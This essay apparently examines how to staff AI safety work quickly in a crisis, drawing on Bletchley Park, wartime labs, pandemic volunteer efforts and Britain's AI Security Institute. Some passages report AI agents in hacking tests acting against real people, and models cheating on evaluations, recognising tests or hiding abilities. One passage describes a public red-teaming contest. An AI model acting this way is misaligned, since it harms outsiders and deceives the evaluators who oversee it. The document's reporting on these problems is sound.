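In 1938 Dilly Knox, the leading British expert on Enigma, knew that the German forces had rewired the commercial version of the machine, but he lacked essential details. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out the wiring. He had also devised a machine, the bomba, that found the settings by exploiting the German practice of enciphering part of each message twice. In July 1939 the Poles shared all this with the British and French at a meeting near Warsaw, as *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* recounts.

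The academics who arrived in September could therefore concentrate on the daily settings. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, looked for a method based on words that a message probably contained. Such a method would still work if the Germans stopped enciphering the same text twice, and in May 1940 they mostly stopped.

| Recruit | Preparation | Start of full-time work | Early contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
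| Alan Turing | Course, and work on Enigma before July 1939 | September 1939 | Groundwork for reading Enigma, by January 1940 |
| Gordon Welchman | Short course in 1938 | 4 September 1939 | Groundwork for reading Enigma, by January 1940 |
| John Herivel | Studied under Welchman at Cambridge | January 1940 | A way to guess settings from German operators' lazy habits, which he thought of within weeks and which paid off in May |
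| Frank Raven | Two correspondence courses | Autumn 1940 | Decoding Japanese diplomatic messages, by about December |

In *The Birth of Ultra*, Welchman describes August 1939 to January 1940 as the critical six months, when he and Turing were laying the foundations. A 90-day crisis that began on the day he arrived, as dated by the Bletchley Park museum, would have ended on 3 December 1939, before they had finished. Grey and Sturdy say most Enigma messages remained unreadable until 1941.

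Herivel was quicker because his idea depended on imagining how a tired German operator might set up the Enigma machine in the morning, which a newcomer could do as well as a veteran. But he still needed colleagues who knew enough about Enigma to recognise that the idea was worth trying.

### Turning code-breaking into simpler jobs

Bletchley's personnel records show how fast it grew.

| Date | Staff |
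|---|---|
| September 1939 | About 200 |
| March 1942 | 1,576 |
| End of 1944 | 8,743 |
| End of the war | 5,781 |

Other estimates differ because several organisations shared the work and historians don't always count the same people. The March 1942 figure is also lower than it would have been a little earlier, because some sections had just moved to London. On the broader count, staff numbers peaked at roughly 10,000, of whom perhaps 1,000 did high-level work such as code-breaking, translation and research. About three-quarters of the staff were women, but few of them got high-level jobs.

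Radio operators at listening stations wrote down enemy messages and sent them to Bletchley. Code-breakers there narrowed down the possible settings, and machine operators tested them. Once the code-breakers had the right settings, typists used modified British cipher machines to turn the messages into readable German. Linguists translated them, and clerks indexed the details, because a single message often meant little until someone compared it with hundreds of others.

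By the end of 1942, the agency had 49 bombes, machines that tested Enigma settings by Turing's method. Of the 630 people who ran them, 571 came from the Women's Royal Naval Service (the Wrens), according to *historical background*, an account of the machines.

More detailed records exist for a section led by the mathematician Max Newman, which attacked another German cipher machine, known at Bletchley as Tunny. The table uses figures from Codes and Ciphers' *The Newmanry History* (1945), part of an internal report.

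| Staff in Newman's section | April 1943 | September 1943 | September 1944 | April 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breakers | 2 | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Wrens | 16 | 16 | 180 | 273 |
| Engineers | 0 | 7 | 23 | 28 |
| Administrators | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

By the end there were about 12 Wrens for each code-breaker. Nearly all the Wrens were 17½ to 20 when they joined, and none had studied mathematics at university. They spent up to two weeks learning the teleprinter alphabet and how the Tunny machine worked, toured the section and took a written test. Each then got a fixed job so she could become good at it, as Codes and Ciphers describes.

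The code-breakers moved to a different job every week. This was somewhat inefficient, but it kept them familiar with the whole process, and most of their important ideas came from routine work. The first 13 came from other parts of GC&CS, and outsiders joined only after July 1944, according to Codes and Ciphers. The section therefore had experienced people to design the work before it took in large numbers of beginners.

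A separate section, led by Ralph Tester, decoded the Tunny messages. Its supervisors checked that operators had set up the decoding machines correctly. Codes and Ciphers reports that operators new to the work learned enough about Tunny to fix minor faults themselves and sent harder ones back to the experts.

Newman's maintenance engineers took months to become fully effective. The people who should have trained them were often too busy building new machines, a problem with adding staff that Brooks later described. Some engineers taught themselves and then passed on what they had learned.

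Dividing the work also made much of it dull. Managers in the office where typists decoded messages recorded the output of each machine and worker, because staff the government had ordered to work there took no interest in the work. Radio operators wrote to a union journal that it was boring to listen to a quiet frequency for hours when nobody told them what the work was for. One suggested sending a few colleagues to visit Bletchley. The listening station at Sandridge caught 35% of its target messages in January 1944, while four other stations caught between 49% and 64%. Low morale may have contributed, although Sandridge may also have had harder signals to catch.

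Grey's *Decoding Organization* places the change to a more factory-like organisation in 1940–42. The code-breakers and translators kept much of the freedom of university life, while people in nearby buildings worked under close supervision. GC&CS had not planned the change. Smith's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014) argues that the agency turned to machines only when a series of crises forced it to, and that some of its older language scholars were less open to them.

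A shortage of junior staff was one of the crises at Bletchley Park. In October 1941, Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote directly to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, to ask for more clerks, typists and machine operators. Churchill ordered officials to give the request extreme priority, and four weeks later the head of the secret service reported that Bletchley was rapidly getting the staff it needed.

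### Radar and the atomic bomb

American radar scientists also started from another country's invention, the cavity magnetron, which a British mission brought to the United States in September 1940. It produced short radio waves with far more power than any American equivalent. Radar finds objects by sending out radio pulses and detecting the echoes, and shorter waves allow an antenna small enough for an aircraft.

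The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened its Radiation Laboratory that autumn to build radar sets around the magnetron. Many of the first recruits were nuclear physicists who had worked with complicated electronics but knew little about radar. Edward Bowen, who had developed airborne radar in Britain, stayed to help them. In early January 1941, about two months after the laboratory opened, a set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from buildings across the river in Boston, and in February the team detected an aircraft. The team still had to turn these experiments into equipment aircrews could rely on.

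At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb, secrecy made it harder to train newcomers. They knew plenty of physics, but many had not been allowed to learn what other wartime teams had discovered. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave a short series of lectures that explained the project's purpose, summarised what physicists knew and set out what they still had to measure or calculate. His colleague Edward Condon turned the lectures into notes, the *Los Alamos Primer*, which the laboratory gave to later arrivals.

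A few lectures were enough because the audience had already spent years studying physics. Serber also explained which questions were still open, so newcomers could see where their skills might help. An AI company could write a similar guide for reservists, covering how its models work, how they have failed and what its researchers don't yet understand. It would need to revise the guide whenever it built an important new model.

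### Recruits and projects that failed

Most of what people know about Bletchley comes from its successes. The work stayed secret until 1974, and many of the best-known memoirs are by people who had high-level jobs there. Grey and Sturdy interviewed veterans who had kept in touch with the Bletchley Park Trust, and all of them remembered the place fondly.

Paul Fetterlein, a veteran whom Smith quotes from an earlier interview, complained that newspapers never mention the people who failed. He had heard of two or three suicides among code-breakers who worked for weeks without progress, but had not known any of them. These rumours may be untrue, but de Grey's review confirms that the strain caused mental breakdowns.

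Some academics turned out to be poor managers, so GC&CS recruited managers from business, including Eric Jones, a former textile executive who ran Britain's code-breaking agency after the war. De Grey complained that a government recruiting office sent him people mainly because it could not place them elsewhere. Denniston, who had built the emergency list, lost his position as head of Bletchley in March 1942, during its rapid expansion.

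Talented scientists could also spend a long time on the wrong design. Los Alamos worked for more than a year on a plutonium bomb design that it had to abandon in July 1944, and then reorganised around a different one. Eminent German physicists worked on nuclear energy from 1939 but never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. German cipher experts also failed to realise that the British were reading Enigma.

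Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, suggested that Bletchley's work may have shortened the war by two to four years, though he admitted that such estimates are doubtful. It is even harder to estimate how much of the benefit came from the emergency list, since nobody seems to have recorded how many of the 60 became good code-breakers.

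### How an AI emergency would differ

The war lasted almost six years in Europe, so Bletchley could spend months on training and still get years of work from its recruits. A reservist who joined an AI company in a 90-day crisis would need to become useful much sooner.

Code-breakers had an unusually clear way to tell whether they had succeeded, because the right settings turned nonsense into German. Mistakes would usually show, so it was safer to give parts of the work to beginners. In AI safety, a model may pass a test because it is safe or because it has recognised the test, and even experts may not know which. Managers could still give beginners simple tasks, but it would be harder to check what the results meant.

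Britain had also kept a small team of code-breakers together between the wars. GC&CS started in 1919 with 53 employees, about half of them clerks and secretaries. The US Army's equivalent had a planned staff of about 150 at the end of the First World War, but by 1929 only six people were left, and the government closed it. The Army recruited new staff and rebuilt its code-breaking during the 1930s. An AI reserve could shrink in the same way, as the Civilian Response Corps did.

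Bletchley's academics were also easier to spare than AI engineers would be. Alec Dakin, who had studied ancient languages and Egyptology, joined in May 1940 after an Oxford professor suggested it, and the war effort did not need him as an Egyptologist. AI engineers' own employers would need them in an emergency, so they are more like the mechanics and radio operators whom both Bletchley and the armed forces wanted. De Grey's review suggests that Bletchley found enough code-breakers but struggled to find enough of those technicians.

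## Volunteer surges in the pandemic and after

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people offered to help before anyone had a job for them, whereas Bletchley's managers usually knew which jobs they needed to fill. Some volunteers lent their computers, and others gave scientific skills or spare time. A few later tried to form a permanent volunteer team for the next catastrophe, but they struggled to keep the team together.

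### Computers, scientists and phone calls

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Its researchers divide a simulation into many short pieces, which software on the volunteers' computers downloads and runs. The researchers then combine the results statistically. After the project began studying the new coronavirus in early 2020, the number of active devices rose within weeks from tens of thousands to more than a million.

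At first the project's servers could not send out work fast enough, so many of the volunteers' computers sat idle. Technology companies lent more servers. The simulations showed how the virus's spike protein opens and revealed hidden pockets where a drug might attach. The researchers published their main results in 2021. The volunteers didn't need to know any biology, but a small group of scientists still had to choose what to simulate and interpret the results.

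In March 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, launched Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), which invited scientists from other fields to support the country's overworked epidemic modellers. Well over a thousand people replied. They had very different skills, so the organisers had to sort them into groups and find each group a question to work on.

RAMP volunteers reviewed hundreds of new papers within days of their release to help civil servants tell good evidence from bad. This work suits newcomers, since a physicist can spot a coding error in an epidemic model without having built one. Other groups developed their own models, for example of how the virus spreads through indoor air, but this took much longer.

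VaccinateCA began in California in January 2021, when vaccines were scarce and people could not easily find out where to get them. Its volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, phoned pharmacies to ask if they had doses, then posted the answers on a website. They had a working service within days. The group later covered the whole country and shared its data with Google.

| | Who offered help | Who coordinated it | What it delivered |
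|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | Owners of more than a million devices | Software, with a small group of scientists | Protein simulations, mostly published from 2021 |
| RAMP | Well over a thousand people | A committee and group leaders | Reviews within days, models later |
| VaccinateCA | Volunteers, mostly from technology | A small core team | Vaccine locations within days |

Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, explain that before VaccinateCA nobody was responsible for telling people where unused doses were, and that pharmacies threw some away at the end of the day. Admirers credit the group with saving thousands of lives, but the number is hard to know because some of the people it helped would have found a dose anyway. It clearly filled a gap, though, and could do so without permission because it needed only telephones and a website.

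### The cost of changing fields

RAMP's volunteers had to apply their skills to an unfamiliar subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used millions of scientific papers and patents to measure how researchers fare when they do this.

For papers, their measure compares the journals a researcher cites in a new paper with those the same researcher cited before. Each set of citations becomes a list of numbers, one for each journal. If u is the old list and v is the new one, then:

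pivot = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each journal and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u drawn as an arrow. A score of 0 means the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a score of 1 means they cite none of the same journals. Suppose a physicist used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally. The lists are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the pivot is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the physicist now cited only C, the pivot would be 1.

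The impact of researchers' new work fell steeply as they moved further from their earlier work. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty and found it had grown over the past five decades. It appeared across fields and career stages, whether or not researchers had collaborators or funding.

The penalty also applied to scientists who turned to COVID-19. Papers about the virus attracted many citations overall because so many people were working on it, but those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work tended to be cited less.

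RAMP's volunteers may still have done useful work. Citations mostly reflect whether other researchers found a paper useful, often years later. A review that stops a minister from relying on a bad model may never be cited, and neither will a list of pharmacies with spare vaccine. A newcomer who repairs an epidemiologist's software may also do more good than one who writes a paper. But researchers who moved further were also less likely to get their work published, which suggests that some of it was weaker.

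*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the study, praises its data but says it did not look enough at the benefits of pivoting. It also suggests other possible explanations for the study's findings, including the timing of rewards. If work from an unfamiliar angle takes longer to gain recognition, an early citation count will understate its value. That would matter little in a 90-day crisis, which needs work that is useful immediately.

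A contact inside the new field may help. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among people applying to doctoral programmes outside their earlier discipline. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. That result covers admission rather than quality of work, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. Still, a crisis team with no time to assess a stranger might reasonably rely on a trusted expert's recommendation.

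### ALERT, a dormant institution

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had both worked on Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer project that modelled the pandemic and advised several governments. In 2022 they proposed the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT), a standing version of the project for all kinds of global catastrophe. Longtermists believe that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and worry especially about disasters that could end or permanently damage civilisation.

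Kulveit and Leech argued that a small team can sometimes achieve more during a crisis than in years of earlier work, because people can then see the problem and governments may consider policies they would normally reject. A group with experts, contacts and proposals ready could take advantage of this. But paying very capable people to wait for a crisis would waste their time, so Kulveit and Leech proposed a reserve.

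The proposed reserve team would have 30 to 50 members, each with at least a 90% chance of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. They would train together for one or two weeks a year. Kulveit and Leech thought PhD students would be especially suitable, because they can often change projects quickly if their supervisors agree.

A dormant institution would support them. It would already be a legal organisation with a funded bank account and managers on call, so it would avoid some of the delay that a new group faces when it has volunteers but can't yet sign a contract or pay a bill. Someone would watch the news and activate the right team once a risk passed an agreed threshold.

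The proposal also called for more managers than the team would normally need. Epidemic Forecasting had often run short of people who could both do research and manage a project. Its founders thought the project had worked only because the core members already knew one another, and that it would have done much better if they had trained together beforehand. This is their judgement of one project, but it fits the HealthCare.gov rescue, where several of the rescuers had worked together before.

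ALERT soon had a list of about 40 volunteers, funding for a director and a British charity willing to handle its money. After setting up the organisation, the director would usually work about an hour a day, but more than full-time in a crisis. Few people who could run an emergency response would be free to take such a job.

The organisers found a candidate they admired, but ALERT never started operating. Leech blamed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded many longtermist projects, and a lack of support for an organisation with such broad duties and no predictable results. ALERT closed without spending any money.

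### From ALERT to Sentinel

The forecaster Nuño Sempere revived the idea in a cheaper form. In early 2022, he and a colleague had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. Sentinel, which he later founded, says they made about $19,000 on prediction markets but were disappointed that they had not helped enough people leave. He wanted a group that could act on such warnings as well as make them.

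Sempere raised his first money on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. One donor, Joel Becker, offered $5,000 but was seriously concerned that the team might raise an alarm and get no response.

The new project never received ALERT's list of volunteers. Instead, the old organisers wrote to the volunteers and directed them to a new sign-up form. A "supermajority" did not sign up, though they only had to fill in the form. If the list still had 40 names and at least two-thirds dropped out, no more than 13 people remained. Some may have disliked the new plan or missed the message, but a reserve can't assume that most people on its list will stay when new organisers take over.

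Sentinel then looked for "capable strays". Sentinel's *Emergency response team* describes them as capable, independent people who could quickly switch to something new, perhaps because they had no traditional job. Focusing on them reduces double-counting, since a freelancer has no large employer responding to the same crisis, but it also excludes many people with inside knowledge of AI companies or government agencies.

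The team had grown to nine members by the time Iran attacked Israel in April 2024. Sentinel had warning both a week and a day before the attack, and partially convened the team during and after it. The members learned how to meet faster but took no action. Sempere later told Manifund's donors that he felt much better about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than about responding to it.

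By November 2025 Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted, but had put none of it into emergency response. Sur and Sempere wrote that they had given response work less priority that year because they lacked funds. They also called their earlier approach to the reserve unnecessarily limiting. They now planned an alert system that anyone could join, which would ask volunteers about their skills at sign-up.

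| Proposed item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alert system, including its first year | $130,000 |
| Head of emergency response, per year | $150,000 |
| Fund that can pay out within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |
| Total | $425,000 |

An open alert system could reach far more people than a nine-person team, but its operators would know less about each of them. It would be closer to a standby roster than a reserve, and officials have often had trouble deploying the people on their rosters. The drills would therefore be a good place to start, since they would show how many people respond.

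Sentinel's website still lists nine people on an emergency response team it describes as "somewhat inactive", and the organisation is potentially looking for someone to lead it. Two of the nine, Sempere and his co-founder Rai Sur, also run Sentinel, and Sempere is one of its forecasters. Both would be needed in their other roles during an emergency, so the team would not have all nine members full-time.

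### Keeping volunteers together between emergencies

Sentinel's forecasters have lasted much better than its responders. They were still publishing weekly reports in April 2026, when *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) gave their estimate of a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause over $15 billion in damage within a year. The responders were mostly waiting for an emergency, whereas the forecasters have a regular task, readers who expect the results, and part-time pay, though less than they could earn elsewhere.

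Regular work seems to matter here, as it does for the Epidemic Intelligence Service and the nuclear emergency teams, but its effect is hard to separate from that of pay because the forecasters have both. ALERT's organisers doubted that binding contracts would work and planned small payments between emergencies and larger ones during them. They also hoped that the importance of the work would be enough for people who cared so much about catastrophes. The lost sign-ups suggest this was not enough to keep most people involved once the organisation changed.

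Exercises could give responders something to do. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes grim, a tool that lets people play through imagined disasters with an AI system's help and is meant partly to train Sentinel's team. Such games are cheap to run and can cover events that have never happened, but responders still need to practise real tasks together, such as collecting data or setting up a public website.

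Volunteers must also agree on who makes decisions. One early collaborator left Sentinel partly because he wanted more democratic decisions, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly. It was better to discover this disagreement in a quiet period than in the first days of a crisis.

VaccinateCA formed in days without a reserve, which raises a more basic doubt about standing teams. A team formed after a crisis begins has a clear purpose and includes only people who are free. However, it depends on someone suitable who notices the gap and can leave other work immediately. A cheap compromise would be to keep a legal organisation, some money and two or three managers ready, and recruit most of the volunteers when the need is clear.

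### When offers of help cost too much

Someone has to read each offer of help, and managers have the least time for this at the start of a crisis. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 offers take 250 hours, or about 31 working days for one person. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many of the volunteers are usable and how long they stay.

The table shows what share of offers must be usable for the effort to break even, assuming each usable volunteer takes up one hour of staff time for every five hours they work.

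| Each usable volunteer works for | If staff and volunteer time are worth the same | If staff time is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 8% | 47% |
| Five days | 0.8% | 5% |

Organisers should be wary of recruiting many people who can each spare only an afternoon, unless the work needs almost no screening or supervision. Folding@home could accept a million devices because software assigned the work. VaccinateCA's phone calls were simple enough to divide among many people. RAMP's scientists needed more individual attention, so it made sense to put them in groups that could work on one question for months.

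Volunteers can also take up the time of people outside their organisation. Every call to a pharmacy interrupts someone who could be giving vaccinations. VaccinateCA probably saved pharmacists time overall, because one call could replace hundreds from people with the same question. Ten separate groups calling the same pharmacies would have lost much of that benefit. An extra epidemic model can likewise be a burden if officials have to read it and learn nothing new.

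In an AI emergency, volunteers could do some useful work without access to a company's systems. During a wave of AI-written propaganda, a scenario Sentinel's founders have imagined, volunteers might collect examples from the public and build websites that detect it. A dangerous fault in a popular model would be harder to handle. Thousands of people might test the model and send the company the same few reports, and its security staff could struggle to tell the testers from attackers. The company could reduce the load by publishing a list of known problems and asking for evidence in a standard form, much as organisers of public red-teaming contests do.

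## What newcomers can do in AI safety, and how soon

A good project manager could help an AI safety team within days, while an outsider might need most of a year before changing a company's model unsupervised. The time needed depends mainly on what people must know before they start. The times in the table are rough estimates for experienced people who have already been vetted and have accounts and a colleague to answer questions.

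| What the job needs | Two example tasks | Ramp-up time | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Schedule staff and computers for tests; write daily updates for officials | 2–10 days | Usually a delay, but an update could reveal a secret |
| Skill from another field | Secure the computers that run the tests; judge whether a model's biology advice would work | 1–4 weeks | A test agent gets out, or a dangerous model looks harmless |
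| Machine-learning experience | Build a new test; repeat another team's experiment | 1–3 months | Managers rely on a wrong result |
| Knowledge of one company's models and code | Change the safeguards on a model in use; find out which training data caused a fault | 3–12 months for an outsider | The fault reaches every user |

Even general jobs differ in how much a newcomer must know about AI. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of evidence up to April 2026, organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but people who manage research programmes need to understand it.

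Opinions differ on how long newcomers need to prepare. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop might be enough for mid-career professionals. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a senior professional would need weeks, but one reader doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. In a crisis, an accountant could start paying invoices on the first day, but someone deciding which experiment gets the last available computers would need more background.

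Specialists from other fields are most useful when they apply the skills they already have. A statistician can check whether one model scored better than another by chance, and a lawyer can draft the agreement that lets outsiders test a model. They would probably do worse at inventing ways to detect deception, given the pivot penalty for researchers who move far from their earlier work.

Mistakes in securing a test can harm people outside the lab. In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. They did so in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do.

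Designing a new test takes longer to learn because models can mislead the tester. The same month, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its evaluations of their hacking abilities. A newcomer who looked only at the final scores might credit a model with a skill it doesn't have.

Outsiders have the most to learn when the work involves a company's own products. MATS, which runs a large research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the leading AI companies mostly use their existing engineers to build safety measures into products, because these engineers already know the systems. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not also make it worse at coding or following instructions. Engineers can't learn to manage these trade-offs outside the companies.

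### Evidence from training programmes

Three programmes give some idea of how quickly people can learn AI safety research. ARENA is a short course in London that teaches practical skills. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program give people a research project and an experienced mentor. The figures in the table come from ARENA, Anthropic, MATS's *Summer 2026* and a later MATS page.

| | ARENA | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
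|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 weeks, the first optional | 10–12 weeks, with a further 6–12 months for some | 4 months |
| Size | 26 people finished in June 2026 | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | More than 200 since early 2025 |
| Earlier experience | 12 of the 26 had or were studying for doctorates, and 8 had worked in AI safety | No AI safety experience required | No doctorate or machine-learning experience required |
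| Mentoring | Daily teaching | At least an hour a week with a mentor | Close work with a company researcher |
| Output | A project in the last week | More than 215 publications in four years | More than 65% of fellows have published |
| Later jobs | 6 of the 26 had full-time safety jobs to go to | 75% of fellows from before 2026 work in the field | More than 35% joined Anthropic |

ARENA's participants rated their skill at testing language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a good course can roughly halve the learning time for people who already program well.

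The course could not have started quickly in an emergency, though. Applications opened on 24 February 2026 and teaching began on 25 May, so a 90-day crisis starting the day applications opened would have ended before the first lesson. MATS took applications for its summer 2026 programme from mid-December and told applicants the results in March and April, for a June start.

The job figures may also overstate the programmes' effect. All six ARENA participants with jobs to go to had their offers before the course began. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the fellowship had improved their research or technical skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CVs. Some alumni may therefore have found work partly because employers respect the programme. Successful alumni were probably also more likely to answer the survey.

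Success rates have fallen slightly at the two fellowships. MATS used to put the share of its alumni working in the field at about 80%, and now puts it at 75%. In a call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic said over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The newest fellows may not have had time to publish. The programme has also grown a great deal since its pilot, for which Anthropic planned 10 to 15 places.

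All of this is weak evidence about an average volunteer. ARENA had about 370 applicants for 30 places in autumn 2025, and 571 applicants in early 2026, of whom 27 started the course. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026). In those 2026 rounds, each programme turned away about 19 of every 20 applicants, and the applicants were unusually interested in the subject. A reserve that accepted everyone who offered to help would consist mostly of people these programmes would have rejected.

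Even careful selection is imprecise. The same analysis found that applicants' details explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the year. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so the test may still have kept out applicants who couldn't program. A reserve could learn more by giving candidates a few days of real work before a crisis than by reading their CVs.

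### A contest open to thousands

Public red-teaming contests can use people with almost no training. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, about 2,200 people looked for faults in language models from eight companies. They worked in 50-minute sessions and had more than 17,000 conversations with the models. Participants chose from a list of challenges, such as getting a model to state something false. Those who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation with an explanation, and graders accepted or rejected each submission.

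A participant's mistake did little harm, because a grader could reject a false alarm. But grading takes time, just as sorting offers of help does. Grading 5,000 findings at six minutes each would take a team of ten about six working days. The graders would also need to know more than the participants.

A contest like this finds faults that an ordinary user could cause. It can't show that a model is safe, and it would probably miss a model that behaved well in conversation but sabotaged long tasks. Still, it would be a good use of volunteers if a company needed to know within a week whether a new safeguard worked.

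### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

In 2023 the British government built a team, almost from nothing, to test frontier models. The table covers the team from June, when its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived. The early figures come from the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) and from Hogarth (2023), in *Second progress report*.

| Date | Technical team | Work |
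|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher in the whole department | Recruitment begins |
| September 2023 | More than 50 years' combined experience | First partnerships with outside organisations |
| October 2023 | Research team three times as large, with 150 years' experience | Research to show at an international summit |
| February 2024 | 23 researchers | Tests of unreleased models have begun |
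| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers | First technical results, from tests of public models in April |

The Taskforce needed 11 weeks to assemble its first team. If a 90-day crisis had begun when Hogarth arrived, the researchers would have had about two weeks left to work on it. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024), published almost eight months after the start, says that tests of unreleased models had begun. By then the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that the institute had tested one frontier model before release.

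This was fast for a new government body. The prime minister released a senior official from his office to run the Taskforce, and leading AI companies promised access to their models. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and another academic, David Krueger, helped for about six months before returning to his other work. The Taskforce also brought in outside organisations such as ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

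The Taskforce also did not have to turn beginners into experts. By January 2024 its team had a combined 168 years of frontier AI experience, or about seven years each if that figure covers only the 23 researchers. It is therefore better evidence of how fast a government can hire experts than of how fast newcomers can learn.

AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, for example on simulated cyberattacks, and tries to break their safeguards. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3 with CAISI, its American counterpart. It has also tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. In an emergency, AISI could start much of this work without recruiting anyone. Teaching the 60 reservists from the earlier example would occupy nearly a third of its technical staff full-time, so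 it would do better to add them in small groups.

### People, mentors or ways in?

People who work on AI safety disagree about why the field struggles to fill jobs. Some say it has too few people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* puts the number working on existential risks from AI at between about 1,100 and a few thousand, while the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000. Security experts seem especially scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on one specialist site required security skills, yet few programmes train people for this work.

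But plenty of people want to do research. The review projects that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work inside, told Transformer, "Academia is not hurting for students."

Hiring managers told MATS that there were too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little help. Some interviewees said that even a three-month project was often too short to tell who could work independently. AI systems may also take over some of the simpler tasks on which juniors usually learn.

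MATS's figures complicate this explanation. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have about 80 places. Willing mentors were not scarce, though some may not have been good enough. Mentoring a fellow is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee, since the minimum is an hour a week during a 12-week fellowship.

Others think the field has enough capable people but lacks good ways for them to enter. *A proposed strategy* points out that established professionals can rarely leave a job for a badly paid three-month fellowship with no promise of work afterwards. The interviews for *AI safety is maturing* suggest that organisations fill operations and management jobs mainly through personal connections, so good outsiders may never be considered. One commenter on *A proposed strategy* replied that some difficulty usefully shows who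 is committed, but accepted that it also keeps out people with families to support.

These explanations fit different jobs. Research has many applicants and too few supervisors, security needs more specialists, and management needs better ways to judge outsiders. In a crisis, the shortage of supervisors is probably the most serious, because nobody can train a senior researcher in a few weeks. A reserve should therefore recruit supervisors as well as people to supervise. It could start with the mentors MATS had no room for, although many of them would have other urgent work.

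### A security engineer's first 30 days

Suppose that a reservist, an experienced security engineer who has already been vetted, joins a team that tests frontier models. She knows networks well but has never tested an AI model. Her job is to make sure that AI agents can't get out of the test environment.

| Days | Her work | Veterans' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Gets her accounts working, watches a test and reads about past accidents | 6 hours |
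| 4–9 | Maps every route from the test computers to the outside world | 8 hours |
| 10–16 | Tries those routes with harmless data and ranks the gaps she finds | 6 hours |
| 17–23 | Closes the worst gaps while a veteran reviews each change | 10 hours |
| 24–30 | Checks the set-up of new tests alone and reports problems | 4 hours |

She gives the team something useful in the second week, a list of gaps it may not have known about. Teaching her and checking her work takes 34 hours, or just over four working days. The earlier example assumed 15 days of a veteran's time for each newcomer. She needs less because she has done most of the job before.

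A security engineer could shorten the first stage by preparing at home. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 and a guide to its engineering methods in June 2026. Both are free, so a reserve could ask its security engineers to set up a practice test before anyone calls them up.

Her most likely serious mistake is blocking too much. If she closes a connection the test needs, the model may fail because of that and look less capable than it is. The team should rerun a test with a known result after each change. After 30 days she could probably protect most new tests without help. But if a model failed at a simulated attack, she should still ask a colleague whether it lacked the ability or was hiding it.

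## Moving AI company staff from capabilities to safety

AI companies already employ many people who could help in a safety emergency. Many of them do capabilities work, which is research and engineering to make AI systems more capable. If managers moved some of these employees to safety work, the employees would already have accounts and colleagues at the company, and would know its models and code, which an outsider might need 3 to 12 months to learn.

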